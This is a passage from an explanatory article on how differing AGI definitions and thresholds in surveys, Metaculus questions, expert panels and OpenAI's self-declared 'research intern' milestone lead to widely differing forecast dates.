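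The later surveys kept the old milestones, even where the researchers running them thought AI had already reached them. The questions ask about future years, so respondents gave future dates even for these milestones. This may partly explain why 15 of the 18 milestones that Grace and colleagues compared had later dates in the 2022 and 2023 surveys than in 2016. The 2023 respondents also gave at least a 50% chance that AI could fine-tune a language model on its own by 2028. That date may be too late, since some of TasteVal's tasks in 2026 already had an AI agent write and run fine-tuning code.

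### Metaculus's "weakly general AI" question

The forecasting website Metaculus uses a short list of tests rather than "every task". It asks when a single system will pass four tests and so count as the first "weakly general AI". *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?* summarises the tests, all of which a typical college-educated person should supposedly pass easily.

**Turing test.** The system must convince judges in a text conversation that it is human, to the standard of the Loebner Silver Prize, an award from a former annual contest. According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), Ethan Mollick, a professor who studies the use of AI, credited OpenAI's GPT-4.5 with an equivalent result. But *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that this is the hardest of the four tests because it is the only adversarial one, in which judges try to expose the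 machine. The best-known result for GPT-4.5 came from five-minute chats, which give judges little time to do that, so the test appears to have been met only if the standard is read loosely.

**Winograd schemas** are multiple-choice questions about what a word refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", "it" means the trophy. The system has to score 90% on a version where people also score at least 90%. Mollick credited GPT-3 with reaching this threshold. Much stronger models have followed, so accuracy is unlikely to be the obstacle, though scores on old public questions could be inflated if the models saw those questions in training.

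**SAT mathematics.** The system has to reach the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, using only images of the pages. In 2016 that was 600 out of 800. About three quarters of students score below this, so the task is a little harder for people than stated in the question. Mollick credited GPT-4 with passing. One version of the criteria also requires that the training data contain fewer than ten SAT exams, which outsiders cannot check when developers keep the data secret.

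**Montezuma's Revenge.** The system has to explore all 24 rooms of this Atari game from the screen image, after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play. At 60 frames a second, 100 hours is 21.6 million frames. DeepMind's agent beat the human baseline on all 57 Atari games within 390 million frames, which is 18 times as many, and it could not converse or take exams. A language model that has read a guide to the game might need much less practice. GPT-6 Astra's success on ARC-AGI-3 makes this more plausible, but Montezuma's Revenge also requires precisely timed jumps. In February 2026, Mollick considered Montezuma's Revenge the only test that AI had not yet passed.

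Mollick named three different models for the first three tests, but the question requires one unified system. According to the wording Andy Matuschak quotes in his notes, the system must be able to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem, for example, and must not be "cobbled together" from specialised parts. *None of these indicators actually imply that the “AGI” meeting them would be dangerous or catastrophic to humanity* argues that this requirement excludes less than it seems to. A developer could fine-tune one network on SAT problems, Winograd schemas and Montezuma's Revenge. The network would be a single system and could discuss its answers, although the extra training would probably make it worse at unrelated tasks.

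The Metaculus community's median date has moved later even as models have improved. It was 18 October 2025 when the betting market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* opened. By July 2026, Metaculus's question list gave 23 August 2028. One bettor in the betting market had bet against 2025 because of the 1980s video game Montezuma's Revenge and the unified-system clause. Leading developers have little commercial reason to run the game under these conditions, so the median date partly reflects when forecasters expect someone to try.

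### Metaculus's "first general AI system" question

The "first general AI system" question has stricter criteria and is not limited to virtual tasks:

| Criterion | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio | No known pass |
| Control a robot that assembles a detailed model car from written instructions | No known demonstration |
| Score at least 90% on average on MMLU, and at least 75% in every subject | Average within reach since about late 2024; the condition for every subject is less certain |
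| Solve 90% of the interview-level problems in the programming test APPS on the first attempt | Plausible for current models, but developers now mostly report newer tests |

The required average on MMLU is slightly above the test's estimated expert baseline, a score that no single person could plausibly reach. An accurate model could also fall short of the 75% required in every subject if one subject's answer key contained enough errors.

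The question remains unresolved because of its robot and long Turing test requirements. A system could outperform every office worker and still fail if nobody connected it to a robot with sufficiently precise hands. In July 2026, the median forecast was October 2032, about four years later than the median for the weaker question. Since both forecasts come from the same website and similar numbers of forecasters, the stricter criteria probably account for most of that gap.

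The question can resolve through a direct demonstration, a "confident credible statement" by the developers that their system meets the criteria, or a majority vote by the question's author and two AI experts. Even a question with detailed criteria may therefore be decided by a developer's word or a vote among three people.

### Professionals and programmers as the standard

The Forecasting Research Institute, which also runs ForecastBench, asks a panel of experts about a threshold closer to virtual work. To count as AGI, a system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. This is similar to the "expert" level in Google DeepMind's grid, except that falling short in a single occupation disqualifies the system.

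In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the institute reports a median date of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, assuming that AGI arrives before 2100. The median probability was 80% that most of the panel will agree by 2100 that AGI exists. Treated as one forecast, the experts' figures imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80%), so the chance would reach 50% after 2050. This is approximate because the two medians may come from different people.

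Readers can easily misunderstand which question such a panel answered. *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's announcement of the panel, presented one result as a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. A commenter objected that the underlying report did not support this reading. If forecasters are asked what share of a panel will later choose a scenario, an answer of 23% does not mean that the scenario has a 23% chance.

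The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, also uses much narrower thresholds. An "automated coder" could replace the whole programming staff of a leading AI company. A "superhuman coder" could do the work of the company's best programmer faster, and cheaply enough to run in many copies. The group's 2025 scenario *AI 2027* had superhuman coders arrive in March 2027, but as one possible course of events, not a median forecast. Neither kind of coder would need to practise law, treat patients or decide which research is worth doing, so either could arrive well before the institute's AGI without either forecast being wrong.

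### How much comes from wording and how much from belief

The 50% dates in these forecasts run from 2028 to 2098:

| Forecast | Threshold | Physical work included? | 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, July 2026 | Four tests, "weakly general" | No | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | Four tests, "general" | Yes, one test | October 2032 |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Every task, better and more cheaply | Yes | 2042 |
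| Forecasting Research Institute experts, 2026 | 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | No | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Every occupation, better and more cheaply | Yes | 2098 |

The surveys give the cleanest evidence of how wording affects forecasts, because AI Impacts asked the same population of researchers different questions at the same time. In 2024, changing "every task" to "every occupation" moved the forecast date by 56 years. In 2023, changing only the format of the HLMI question moved it by 17 years.

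Comparing different groups' answers to the same wording shows the effect of beliefs. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a separate survey that used the HLMI definition. Half of its respondents expected HLMI by 2030 and 90% by 2040. Their median is 12 years earlier than that of AI Impacts' researchers. Most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less, and three quarters gave more than a 10% chance that HLMI would have extremely bad results, such as human extinction. Beliefs also differ among researchers. In the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, respondents with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those with degrees from North America.

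AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* appears to describe the same respondents and gives the same 2030 median, but it defines HLMI as being better than people at every cognitive task, whereas Epoch AI read the definition as including robotics. If some respondents also left out robotics, part of the 12-year difference comes from wording.

Different beliefs about AI progress probably explain why the institute's experts gave a later date (2050) than AI Impacts' researchers (2042). The institute's threshold leaves out physical work and sets no cost limit, which should make it easier to reach, and its experts answered more than a year later, after rapid progress. The 90th-percentile standard and the requirement that most of the panel agree make it harder to reach, but the later date is hard to explain by wording alone.

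Differences in wording account for the largest single gap, but differences in belief can also move a date by a decade or more, even under similar definitions. A forecast date means little unless the reader knows the threshold and who made the forecast. Changes in one group's answers to the same question are easier to interpret. The HLMI date moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years between 2022 and 2023, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT.

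### OpenAI's research intern

AI companies also announce thresholds in advance, and some of them judge for themselves whether they have met them. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, Sam Altman predicted in October 2025 that OpenAI would have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a more capable AI researcher by March 2028. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached the first goal "according to our measurements". The post defines a research intern as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

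Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) points out that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the result. The definition has no required success rate and no limit on how much a person may help, so whether a system counts as an intern depends on how much supervision an intern may need. This matters because, by OpenAI's own figures, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours over the previous six months.

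The November 2026 instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives success rates for agents working on their own:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These figures cover tasks of up to about one working day, while the definition includes tasks of a few days. They also use a stricter standard than the definition, which allows human direction. They therefore neither confirm nor refute the September claim.

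The growth in the success rate is also uncertain. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of it may reflect changes in which tasks researchers hand over. Suppose agents always succeed at 60% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones. If 26% of tasks are easy, the overall rate is 0.26 × 60 + 0.74 × 10, or 23%. If 72% are easy, the overall rate doubles to 46%, even though the agents have not improved. If researchers instead gave harder tasks to agents they had come to trust, the success rate could understate the agents' improvement. Real success rates do differ by type of work. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* lists 79% for monitoring training runs, 58% for analysis and 25% for writing the software that runs finished models.

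OpenAI had an AI system classify whether each task succeeded, and its September chart left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. If 40 of 100 tasks succeed, 40 fail and 20 are uncertain, this method gives a success rate of 50%, although the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. An outside judge could examine the uncertain cases, but would need access to OpenAI's records.

Evidence of failure doesn't settle the matter either. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) notes that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. If the definition required success on, say, 80% of such tasks, outsiders could use results like these to check the claim. But a system could fail many of the tasks and still meet a definition that requires only that it "can carry out" such tasks.

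OpenAI's claim could still be true. The company published the intervention rates and the low scores along with the favourable ones, and its agents clearly do a lot of work. In August, they ran for the equivalent of 3.1 working days for every day of human labour, though eWeek notes that this measures how much work people hand over, not how many researchers the agents could replace.

The closest thing to a human comparison is an internal OpenAI poll reported by Infobae. Of 28 researchers, 27 preferred working with the company's newest internal model to having a mid-career engineer and a 2024 model. This suggests the agents are very useful, although a preference can reflect speed and convenience as much as quality, and the researchers were rating their own employer's product.

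Contributions to research ideas are harder to grade. For GPT-6 Astra, the researchers who led pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) credited people with every central idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some described developing ideas in conversation with OpenAI's coding assistant Codex. One said the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. A judge would need a rule for dividing credit, and the March 2028 goal of an automated AI researcher will make that rule more important. OpenAI still has time to publish such a rule, a required success rate and a limit on human help, and to let an outside evaluator apply them.
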